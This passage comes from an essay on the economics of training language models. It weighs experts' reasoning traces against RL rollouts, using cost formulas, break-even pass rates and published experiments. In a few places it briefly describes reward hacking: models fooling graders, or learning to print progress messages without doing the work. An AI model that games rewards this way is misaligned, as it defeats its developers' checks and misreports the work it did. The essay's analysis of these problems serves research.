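Newer models also do the same work with fewer tokens. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) describes an Epoch AI comparison on a set of university-level maths problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to get about 27% of them right. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 matched that score on its low-effort setting with 5 million.

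The price per token for a given level of model ability also falls over time. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports a more than tenfold drop between April 2023 and March 2025. Estimates of how fast costs fall vary widely with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems but only about threefold on a harder set. A lab could presumably repeat R1-Zero's training today for much less than $202,000. But labs spend the savings on bigger models and harder tasks, so the cost of a typical frontier task can rise even as the cost of any particular task falls.

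### Why computing costs behave differently from wages

An order for 1,000 long legal traces would take 200 lawyers almost 19 weeks. DeepSeek's 512 GPUs produced R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts in 198 hours, or about 27,000 an hour. The rollouts were on far shorter problems, but the more important difference is that a lab can speed up rollouts by adding chips, without interviewing more people or explaining the guidelines to them. With enough chips, it can run all the rollouts in a group at once, and thousands of groups in parallel.

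The chips that generate rollouts don't have to be in one place. Pretraining can tie up tens of thousands of GPUs working in step, but separate rollouts need little communication with each other until the weight update. Patel and AJ point to Intellect-2, a reasoning model that the company Prime Intellect trained by RL on computers around the world. A lab can therefore add chips when they are free and release them when customers need them, whereas human specialists tend to leave if their work is increased and cut in the same way.

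Hardware also improves far more than experts' working speed does. Patel and AJ expected Nvidia's NVL72 systems, in which 72 chips share their memory, to let labs run more and longer rollouts per problem.

Computing can still become scarce. The ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its computing costs fell to 1.72 in the third quarter of 2026, and Sacra reports that the company attributed this mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. A lab that needs more chips at short notice pays extra for them, much as it would for more lawyers. But the supply of chips is larger and less specialised, since a lab can use the same chips for legal tasks one day and chemistry the next.

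### Costs outside the formula

Token prices cover the model's side of a rollout but not the environment, which usually runs on separate servers with ordinary processors. A group of 64 rollouts needs 64 copies of the repository, each with its own files and tests. Patel and AJ write that connections can drop, a model can use up a machine's memory, or an environment can respond so slowly that much of the rollout is spent waiting. Engineers also have to save progress so that a crash doesn't destroy hours of work, and stop the model from getting out of the environment. Patel and AJ think labs should spend more on environments, and suggest realistic ones that each run on tens or hundreds of processors.

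The cost of grading depends on the method. Running the date library's tests takes seconds and costs almost nothing. If another model grades the work by reading a full transcript of 500,000 tokens, the input costs $4 per rollout at Fable 5.2's price, or $256 for a group of 64. If it reads only a final memo of 5,000 tokens, the input costs four cents per rollout.

GRPO can't calculate any advantages until the last rollout in the group has finished. Suppose seven rollouts take ten minutes and one takes forty. If the chips running the first seven then sit idle, the group uses only 34% of the chip time the lab has paid for. Labs reduce this waste by starting other tasks on idle chips, but then some rollouts come from a slightly older version of the model than the one they update. DeepSeek accepted a small mismatch of this kind. It generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches,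 so the weights had already changed 15 times by the last batch. The ratio $\rho_i$ in the update corrects for such differences as long as they stay small.

Labs also pay for runs they never use, because training can become unstable or reward hacking can go unnoticed for days. Published costs seldom include these failed runs. The $202,000 for R1-Zero covers only the final run, not DeepSeek's earlier experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on a different set of chips.

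### Ten thousand years of tasks

R1-Zero was a small run by the standards of pretraining. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) estimated how much work a lab would need to give a model if RL used as much compute as pretraining. They measured the work by how long people would take to do each task once, regardless of how many rollouts the model makes. They estimated that DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 maths problems, which would take one person six years of nonstop work at five minutes each. They put the compute for R1's RL at $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and for pretraining a frontier model at about 1,000 times as much. Multiplying six years by 1,000 gives 6,000 years, and they settled on 10,000 as the right order of magnitude. They compare this with the labour that went into Windows Server 2008 or the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

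Both of the inputs from DeepSeek look wrong. The 600,000 is the number of reasoning samples that DeepSeek collected for fine-tuning. R1-Zero's steps and passes through the data imply only about 208,000 different questions, or two years of work, which would reduce the estimate to 2,000 years. But $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations is also too many. To fit them into R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours, each chip would have to sustain more than $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second, which is beyond an H800 at the 16-bit precision common in training. If the true figure was a quarter as large, pretraining uses 4,000 times as much computing and the estimate rises to 8,000 years. The errors roughly cancel out, so 10,000 years is still a reasonable guess for training that resembles R1's. A lab that used 64 rollouts per task instead of 16 would use the same amount of computing on a quarter as many tasks.

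Ten thousand years of continuous work is 87.6 million hours. Paying people $100 an hour to do it once would cost about $8.8 billion, enough to pay Mercor's contractors for 12 years at the May 2026 rate of $14 million a week. Accepted traces of that work would cost more. In the previous section's example, an accepted trace of a 40-hour task cost 2.8 times the pay for doing the task. At that ratio, the traces would cost about $25 billion, or about $70 billion if the work were all five-minute maths problems.

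DeepSeek's accounts allow a direct comparison of human and model attempts at five-minute problems. Ten thousand years is enough time for about 1.05 billion such problems. At R1-Zero's cost of roughly $1 per question, the computing would cost about $1 billion and cover around 26 attempts at each problem. One human attempt at each, with no record of the reasoning, would cost $8.8 billion. A larger model than R1-Zero would cost more to run. Neither total includes the work of finding or making a billion suitable problems with answers that software can check.

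## How task length changes both costs

On five-minute maths problems, automated rollouts cost far less than human work. As tasks get longer, the price of a human trace rises roughly in proportion to the hours worked. Rollouts also become more likely to fail, so the lab pays for more failed rollouts per success.

Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), illustrates the cost of human work with a chart from METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Hiring a software engineer for an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as for a one-hour task. The cost of traces is a little less closely proportional to task length, because writing and review take up a larger share of a short job.

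### The break-even pass rate

Suppose a rollout costs $R$ and succeeds with probability $p$. The lab needs $1/p$ attempts on average to get one success, so a success costs $R/p$. If a human trace of the same task costs $H$, the two prices are equal at a pass rate of

$$p^* = \frac{R}{H}.$$

Above this rate, a successful rollout is cheaper than a trace.

The bare price of a 40-hour professional task was $9,000. If a rollout of half a million tokens is enough, it costs $7.50 at Mechanize's price, and the break-even pass rate is about 0.08%, or one success in 1,200 attempts. If the task needs ten times as many tokens, the rollout costs $75 and the break-even rate is about 0.8%, or one in 120. So even at the higher token count, a model that fails 99% of its attempts at a week's work can produce successes more cheaply than an expert. Using the full price of an accepted trace, $16,800, would lower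 both break-even rates further.

This comparison leaves out the cost of the task and the grader. An expert needs only the assignment, but a rollout also needs an environment and a way to score the result. If these extras cost $4,500 and the lab gets only one success from them, the break-even rate doubles. If it gets 16 successes, the extras add about $281 to each and barely change the break-even rate.

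The grader also has to be extremely accurate when successes are rare. Suppose it wrongly accepts one bad attempt in 1,000. At a pass rate of one in 1,200, more than half of the attempts it accepts will be bad, and training will reinforce them. A lab could have an expert check each accepted attempt, but then it would be paying for hours of human review again.

A trace and a successful rollout may also differ in training value. The lab can reuse the trace to train its next model, but it can also learn from failed rollouts if another rollout in the same group succeeded.

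### How fast success becomes rare

METR times engineers on each of its tasks, usually over about four attempts per task, and averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate instead. It then runs AI models on the same tasks and estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-4's time horizon was four minutes.

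METR's original formula for a given model is

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t,$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $\alpha$ reflects the model's ability and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, by the same factor. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily with each doubling. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

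Frontier models are now well past that flat stretch. In November 2026, OpenAI said its agents were finishing 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). At that rate, a success takes slightly more than two attempts on average.

The break-even rate matters for tasks far beyond a model's horizon, where whether the model reaches it depends heavily on how its success rate falls with task length. Suppose a model has a horizon of eight hours, and the prices of traces and rollouts both grow in proportion to task length. The odds of success might halve each time the task doubles in length, as in METR's formula with one particular slope. Or the model could face a constant risk of making a fatal mistake, so that its chance of success halves with every eight hours of work.

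| Task length | Expert's trace | One rollout | One success, if the odds halve with each doubling | One success, if the chance halves every eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $1,800 | $1.50 | $3 | $3 |
| 40 hours | $9,000 | $7.50 | $45 | $240 |
| 160 hours | $36,000 | $30 | $630 | $31 million |

If the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, people become cheaper only for tasks of about 9,600 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work. If the risk of a fatal mistake stays constant throughout a task, they become cheaper at 82 hours. Nguyen and Fithian's curve looks more like the first assumption over the task lengths METR tested, but it provides little evidence about tasks that take months.

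Tasks of the same length can also differ in difficulty, which an average pass rate doesn't show. A pass rate of 17% on 40-hour tasks could mean that the model solves each task about one time in six, or that it always solves about a sixth of the tasks and never solves the rest. In the second case, more rollouts on the unsolved tasks would produce no successes. Nguyen and Fithian's fuller statistical model allows for this by giving each task its own difficulty.

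Rollouts may also get more expensive per hour of human work as tasks get longer. Using METR's 2025 chart, Ord found that xAI's Grok 4 cost $0.40 for each hour of work it replaced at its most efficient, but $13 near the limit of its ability. For GPT-5, the cost rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour, the engineer's rate, on two-hour tasks. Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high. His method probably also overstates the cost near a model's limit, because a budget big enough to reach a two-hour horizon has to cover successes on longer tasks too. Still, at $13 an hour, a rollout on a 40-hour task would cost $520, and the break-even pass rate would be nearly 6%.

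### When a group gives no signal

At low pass rates GRPO also wastes many of its groups, since it learns only from mixed ones, which contain both successes and failures. In a group of $G$ independent rollouts, the chance that all succeed is $p^G$ and the chance that all fail is $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

The last column below divides the price of 64 rollouts at $7.50 each by the share of groups that are mixed.

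| Pass rate | Mixed groups of 16 | Mixed groups of 64 | Cost per mixed group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | $7,700 |
| 2% | 28% | 73% | $660 |
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% | $480 |
| 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% | $480 |
| 98% | 28% | 73% | $660 |

At the break-even rate of one in 1,200, about 5% of groups of 64 are mixed, and the lab spends about $9,200 for each mixed group. Bigger groups don't lower that cost, because when successes are very rare, a group four times as large costs four times as much but is almost four times as likely to be mixed.

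At these rates, a mixed group usually contains only one success. With one success in 64, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +7.9 and each failure −0.13. The update therefore depends heavily on one attempt, which may have succeeded by luck or by fooling the grader. PPO doesn't need mixed groups, but once its second network has learned to predict failure on a task, another failure changes the model very little.

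### One score for half a million tokens

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), Ord argues that RL on long tasks is inefficient even at a good pass rate. He measures feedback in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a well-trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimates that it gains about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, the whole rollout yields at most one bit.

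DeepSeek-R1's answers to hard maths problems ran to more than 10,000 tokens, so RL on them yields less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens. Ord guessed that a model writes a million tokens for a software task that takes a person about an hour and a half. He concluded that RL on such tasks yields roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computing as pretraining does, and that the gap will widen as tasks get longer.

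A rollout yields a full bit only at a pass rate of 50%. At other rates the score is easier to guess in advance, and its average information is

$$I(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A pass/fail result carries an average of 0.14 bits of information per rollout at a pass rate of 2%, and 0.011 bits at 0.1%. If each rollout is half a million tokens long, a lab training at a 0.1% pass rate generates about 44 million tokens per bit.

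Human traces look far cheaper than rollouts per bit. A $9,000 trace of 20,000 tokens, at 3 bits per token, would contain 60,000 bits at 15 cents each, while a bit from a $7.50 rollout costs at least $7.50. But many of the trace's bits concern the expert's phrasing, and the lab doesn't much care whether its model writes "the clause appears defective" or "this clause looks wrong". In his essay for Oxford AIGI, Ord concedes a similar point about pretraining, where the exact wording of a careless online comment is seldom useful, while knowing whether an attempt worked nearly always is. He adds that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a grader with more than two possible scores could provide more than one bit.

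Returns from scaling RL worsen only when the information per token keeps falling, which happens if rollouts keep getting longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of updates, 100 times the computing allows only ten times as many updates. A low but constant rate of information would not by itself make RL scale badly. Even if RL always needed 10,000 times as much computing as pretraining, each further tenfold increase could still help as much as the last.

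In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that a lab needs 10,000 times as much RL computing to match the gain from letting the finished model use 100 times as much computing on its answers. Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the data on RL scaling are limited and that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. It agreed that longer thinking is often the better use of computing for tasks a model can already solve that way. But RL can also teach a model to do tasks that it couldn't do before with any amount of thinking.

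The task lengths on METR's chart kept rising exponentially up to its last entry, Claude Mythos, in May 2026. These measurements can't separate the effect of RL from other improvements, but they give no sign that sparse feedback had stopped models from learning longer tasks. Ord himself thinks RL has succeeded because it teaches narrow skills very deeply, though the training carries over less to other subjects.

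### Shorter tasks and a few demonstrations

The simplest way to avoid a tiny pass rate is to train on easier tasks first and move to harder ones as the model improves. People then have to supply tasks at every level of difficulty, but software can sort them by running the model a few times on each. Task length alone is a poor guide to the order, given the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found.

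A lab can also split a long task into stages and train the model on each one separately. Suppose a 40-hour software project has ten four-hour stages, and the model passes each stage half the time. It completes the whole project about once in 1,000 attempts, so at $7.50 a rollout, one success costs roughly $7,700. If the lab trains on each stage separately, the pass rate is 50%, which is ideal for training. A rollout of one stage costs 75 cents, so getting one success at each of the ten stages costs about $15 in total.

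However, each stage needs its own grader, and every stage after the first needs a starting point that includes the finished earlier work, which has to come from somewhere, such as an engineer's solution. The model also has to learn to join the stages together. If it has practised only on an engineer's tidy intermediate results, it may cope badly with its own. Practising the stages separately also doesn't teach it to notice in hour 30 that it made the wrong choice in hour two.

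Demonstrations can raise the pass rate before RL begins, and DeepSeek gave R1 a small set of starting examples for similar reasons. A lab might buy 20 traces at $9,000 each, or $180,000 in total, and fine-tune the model on them. If this raises the pass rate on similar tasks from 0.1% to 2%, the cost per success falls from $7,500 to $375, and the traces pay for themselves after 26 successes. The improvement is an assumption, and 20 traces might achieve much less. Any benefit would come from making thousands of later rollouts more productive, which the break-even formula leaves out because it treats a trace and a rollout as substitutes.

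### Partial credit

Another remedy is to score progress within a failed attempt. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2026) does this for tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The model writes a program that trains a predictor, and the grader measures the predictor's accuracy on data the model hasn't seen. If accuracy were the only score, a program that can't load the data would score the same as one that saves its answers in the wrong folder but does everything else right.

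Yang and colleagues had a second copy of the model insert print statements into each program, such as one that prints "loaded data" after the loading step. Software then searched the program's output for these messages. A complete failure scored −10, and each of the seven messages found in the output added 0.1, so a program that printed all seven and then crashed would score about −9.3. A valid submission got its real result as its score, generally between −1 and 1.

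The wide gap between −9.3 and −1 discourages reward hacking, because collecting messages earns almost nothing compared with solving the task. Yang and colleagues also kept the second copy frozen during training. If the model under training had inserted its own messages, it would very likely have learned to print them without doing the work.

Yang and colleagues also dealt with a separate problem of long attempts. When many programs run at once, fast ones finish more often and so influence training more. On one text-classification task, the model settled on a method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although a slower one scored 0.65. They corrected this by weighting each update by the program's running time.

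With both changes, a 3-billion-parameter model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on eight of 12 tasks and by 22% on average. Claude worked inside AIDE, software that organises repeated attempts at such tasks. Its weights stayed fixed, while the small model trained on the test tasks themselves. The result shows that RL can make good use of computing on a particular task, but it is weaker evidence of general skill. The researchers also picked tasks on which the small model could already produce a submission in the right format, so they didn't test partial credit on a model that started with no valid submissions.

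Nearly every machine-learning program loads data and trains a predictor, so one short list of milestones worked for all 12 tasks. Legal reviews have no such standard list, so an expert would have to decide which intermediate findings deserve credit. A model could earn that credit and still miss the one risk that matters to the client.

### Scoring each step

Finer scores can show which steps of a rollout helped. A model that judges individual steps is called a process reward model, and the early ones learned from human labels. In 2023 OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in model-written maths solutions. Math-Shepherd soon replaced human annotators with rollouts. A model finished the problem several times from each step of a solution, and the step's label depended on whether those attempts reached the known answer.

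For a maths solution of ten steps, eight attempts from each step make 80 continuations. They average about half the length of a full answer, so at R1-Zero's four cents per rollout they cost about $1.60, less than any expert would charge to label the steps. On a long agent task the comparison can reverse. With 100 actions and eight attempts from each, the lab generates 800 continuations, which use as many tokens as 400 full rollouts and cost $3,000 at $7.50 a rollout. An expert who spends eight hours reading the original rollout costs the lab $1,800. To generate these continuations, the lab would also have to restore the environment to its exact state after each of the 100 actions.

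Research on agents has therefore moved towards getting step scores from existing rollouts. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes this as a second wave of methods, after an earlier wave for long chains of reasoning. Some 2025 work still used extra rollouts, as Math-Shepherd had. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) mentions a method by Choudhury that builds its training targets from extra rollouts, and a later method by Cui and colleagues that infers step rewards from existing rollouts and their final scores, without separate annotation.

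One approach is to compare rollouts that pass through the same situation. Suppose the model has reproduced the crash in 12 attempts at the date library. In six of them it next opens the table of month lengths, and five of those succeed. In the other six it opens the parser, and two succeed. Opening the table looks like the better step, but with so few attempts the difference may be due to what happened later.

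*AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts for this uncertainty by estimating how much of the variation in final scores comes from the chosen action and how much from later events. It gives a step's own score more weight when the action explains most of the variation, and otherwise relies on the score for the whole rollout. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes the two kinds of score using the probabilities the model gave to its own words, on the theory that steps with more uncertain word choices are more likely to be turning points. Neither method needs extra rollouts or human labels.

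Other methods use a language model to judge the steps. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has the model reassess each step after the rollout ends, when the outcome is known. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) summarises a method called TRACE, which scores each turn using the probability a frozen model assigns to the correct answer.

AdaStep improved on its baselines in ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, which simulate household chores, online shopping and school science experiments. In ALFWorld and WebShop, the method that uses the model's own probabilities had the highest average success rates of those compared, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. These tasks are far shorter than a week of professional work, and the models are far smaller than frontier models.

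Comparing rollouts also can't help when they all fail, because there is no difference in outcome to trace back to a step. TRACE can still give a signal in that case, but only for tasks with a known answer that a model can check its progress against. A 40-hour legal review rarely has a known answer, so a lab whose model never completes one still needs easier tasks, partial credit or a demonstration from someone who can do the work.

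## Experiments comparing human data with machine-made data

The break-even calculations assume that a model learns as much from an expert's trace as from a successful rollout. If it learns much more from the expert's trace, that trace could be worth several times the price. The most direct test would train one copy of a frontier model on experts' traces and another on its own rollouts, at equal cost, but no laboratory appears to have published one. The public experiments use smaller models, shorter problems or cheaper kinds of human data, and in most of them the machine-made data works better.

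### What worked examples added to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason from RL alone. Before training, the base model solved 15.6% of the problems on AIME 2024, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad. After training, it solved 77.9% at the first attempt, and 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. As training went on, its answers grew longer, and it increasingly rechecked its steps and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this.

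However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model did poorly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a few thousand worked examples. People wrote very little of the reasoning in these examples and mainly restyled and checked it. According to the supplement to the paper's *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, R1-Zero attempted each problem several times, software kept the readable attempts with correct answers, and DeepSeek-V3 tidied the language.

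*DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for each stage of training. In the table, IF-Eval measures how often a model obeys explicit instructions, such as a word limit. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's.

| Model | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after the starting examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
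| R1 after RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 after fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Finished R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1 had not yet gone through any RL when it scored 59.0% on AIME, so the score does not show that the examples harmed it. The base model scored 15.6%, so training on a few thousand examples produced about 70% of the gain that R1-Zero made over 10,400 steps of RL. DeepSeek could make those examples only because it had already trained R1-Zero.

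The finished R1 beat R1-Zero by only two points on AIME and did worse on graduate-level science questions (71.5 against 75.8) and on a Chinese olympiad (78.8 against 88.1). The extra stages mostly made the model more useful to readers. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, accepting a slight loss of accuracy to make its answers more readable. People contributed less to the jump in AlpacaEval in the last stage than one might expect, because the reward model that graded answers for helpfulness had been trained on 66,000 comparisons judged by DeepSeek-V3.

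One objection is that R1-Zero's base model was pretrained on text that included worked reasoning, some of it from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek tested this by running RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After about 10,000 steps, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. So RL can improve reasoning without leaked traces from a reasoning model, though every base model is trained on plenty of mathematics written by people.

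DeepSeek never trained a version of R1 on traces that people had written from scratch, so we can't tell from its results how much R1 would have benefited from good human traces.

### Earlier evidence

In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind had PaLM 2 models write many solutions to each maths or coding problem. The researchers kept the solutions that passed an automatic check, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process. The resulting models beat versions trained on human-written solutions. *Quiet-STaR* (2024) lists several drawbacks of human-written reasoning traces. They are expensive, limited by their writers' ability and made up of text that the model would be unlikely to write itself.

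When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, one of its researchers said in an accompanying video that a model trained with RL to refine its own chain of thought did even better than one trained on human-written chains. OpenAI published no figures for the comparison. DeepSeek's paper on R1 was the first detailed public account of the method at large scale. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called R1 "quite influential" among people in the field.

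### The same problems, solved by people and by a model

The experiment closest to the trade in expert traces comes from Nvidia. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked former maths competitors, now students, professors and engineers, to solve 50 competition problems and write down their thinking in great detail. They also had QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, attempt each problem 512 times, and kept one correct solution per problem. They roughly matched the human and model solutions in length, at about 3,000 tokens each. Then they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each set separately and tested the two resulting models on 256 problems from recent contests.

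| Training examples | Correct at first attempt | Correct by majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, 20 QwQ traces in the prompt | 5.4% | 13.3% |
| 50 human traces, first version | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| 50 human traces, fourth version | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Fourth version after editing by a model | 7.8–10.0% | 15.6–18.0% |
| 50 QwQ traces | 19.3% | 33.6% |

The model learned almost nothing from the human traces, and the volunteers' revisions didn't help. In the second version, they divided each solution into phases, with headings such as "But wait..." where an approach had failed. In the third, they added simple special cases, as a teacher might. In the fourth, they put every step in the order a solver would discover it, because people tend to write up a solution after finding it and to state conclusions before reasons.

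QwQ's traces, by contrast, still worked after Du and colleagues damaged them. The model scored 21.2% at the first attempt after training on traces that ended in a wrong answer, and 18.7% after training on traces with the ten most common phrases like "but wait" removed. Machine authorship wasn't enough by itself, since training on nearly 5,000 solutions from an ordinary Qwen model, prompted to imitate exploratory thinking, left the model at 11 to 12%. Du and colleagues suspect that QwQ's traces share a consistent structure, while those from several volunteers differ too much in style for a model to learn from 50 of them.

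The price difference is also large. At R1-Zero's four cents per rollout, QwQ's 25,600 attempts would cost about $1,000, or $20 for each trace used, and most of the attempts were unnecessary. In the earlier example, an accepted human trace of a five-minute maths problem cost $100, and the problems QwQ attempted were much harder.

Fifty examples are too few to teach much mathematics, however, so the experiment mainly tested which texts would bring out a skill that Qwen2.5-32B already had. Li and colleagues likewise argue that other small example sets work only if the base model is already capable of the skill. When Du and colleagues trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models on QwQ's traces, the models did no better than the non-reasoning baseline. A lawyer's trace might contain knowledge of legal practice that a model lacks altogether, and this experiment does not measure the value of such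 knowledge.

### Why a model may learn better from familiar text

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, compared larger sets of shorter solutions. They fine-tuned small models either on the human-written solutions in standard maths and programming datasets or on Gemma-2-27B's solutions to problems from the same datasets. They separated Gemma's solutions by whether the final answer was right. They also had Gemma paraphrase human solutions without adding detail. The table gives the highest test accuracy for each kind of solution.

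| Test and trained model | Human | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Human, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths, Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 23% | 19% | 20% |
| Competition maths, Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 34% | 32% | 37% |
| School maths, Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 38% | 40% | not reported |
| Programming, Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 49% | 43% | 45% |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 47% | 45% | 46% |

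Even machine-made solutions with wrong answers were better training data than correct human solutions. On competition maths, the smallest model scored 17% after fine-tuning on human solutions, no better than it did with four examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning.

Chandra and colleagues think that models learn more easily from text close to what they would write themselves. If the wording is unfamiliar, much of the fine-tuning goes into learning it. Before fine-tuning, Gemma-2-2B had an average loss of 0.86 per token on maths solutions written by humans and 0.57 on those written by a larger model in the same family. These losses correspond to a typical probability of about 42% for each correct token in the human text and 57% in the machine text.

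A second reason is probably that machine-written solutions spell out more of the steps a model needs, because the model that wrote them needed those steps too. A person solving an equation can do two steps in her head and write down only the result. A model that learns to reproduce that result has to produce it without the intermediate tokens it would normally use to work it out.

The paraphrases support the idea about style, since they kept the human reasoning and still raised every score in the table that can be compared. But perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text, fell only from 4.00 to 3.87. Such a small change seems unlikely to fully explain a gain of three points, let alone seven, so the rewriting may have improved the solutions in other ways.

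A familiar style does not make up for bad reasoning either. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma write solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas, which were as predictable to the small model as good ones. The small model's accuracy on competition maths was 18% when these solutions made up a quarter of its training set, about the same as with human solutions, but 8% when they made up all of it. Gemma's ordinary wrong answers were far less harmful, because many contained a sound method and a slip in arithmetic. In a hand check of ten solutions with wrong answers and ten with right answers, filtering by final answer alone would have discarded six that had only minor problems and kept four that were fundamentally flawed.

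Readers are not necessarily good judges of which reasoning traces help a model. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) fine-tuned models on several kinds of trace and asked 100 people to rate the traces. DeepSeek-R1's long traces produced the most accurate model, but people found them the hardest to interpret and rated the mental effort they required at 4.59 out of 5. Reviewers at vendors of expert traces approve or reject each trace by reading it, so they may favor a clear, well-argued trace over a rambling one that would be a better training example.

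### What a fixed budget buys

Most comparisons use equal numbers of human and machine-made examples, which ignores the difference in price. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) instead gave both kinds of data the same budget. They studied preference data, where each example has a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. The tasks were holding a helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts. They trained three open models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, first with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses and then with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO makes each preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

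The estimated price of a human example, $1.30, comes from a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the conversations and a 32-billion-parameter model judged each pair of responses 32 times, with the majority deciding the label. This cost 1.02 cents per example for conversations and 1.94 cents for summaries. Nearly all of the money was spent on judging, which cost $1,053 for the conversation data, compared with $16 for writing.

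| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic conversations | Synthetic summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

They also tested budgets of $200, $300 and $400. A third model then compared each trained model's responses to 2,048 prompts with reference responses. The win rate is the share of prompts for which it preferred the trained model's response.

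On conversation, most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which more data stopped helping. Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% at $400 to 79.4% at $1,000, while the share of its responses that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this limit to the quality of the data, since every example came from one small generator and one judge.

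At budgets up to $1,000, the best human dataset, HelpSteer3, barely changed the models' performance. At $13,000, it overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. There were no conversation runs between those two budgets, so human data may have caught up well before $13,000.

Human data never caught up with synthetic data on summaries. Llama's win rate reached 72% with synthetic data and 59% with 10,000 human examples. Qwen, which could already summarise fairly well, started at 41%, fell to 20% with $300 of human data, and recovered only after about $7,800. At $15,600, the largest human budget in the study, it reached 53%, still well below what it achieved with a few hundred dollars of synthetic data. Price can't be the only explanation, because $100 of synthetic data, about 5,200 summaries, produced most of the synthetic gain with half as many examples as the $13,000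 human set.

For almost every model and task, mixing human and synthetic data did worse than using the better source alone. A human example costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one, so even spending 90% of the budget on human data buys 14 synthetic examples for each human one. Banerjee and colleagues therefore tried budget splits from 95:5 to 99:1 in favour of human data, at $13,000 in total. Llama's mixtures scored 52 to 56% on summaries, below both pure sources. The experiments blended both sources in a single training run, so they don't rule out using a little human data for a particular weakness or at a different stage.

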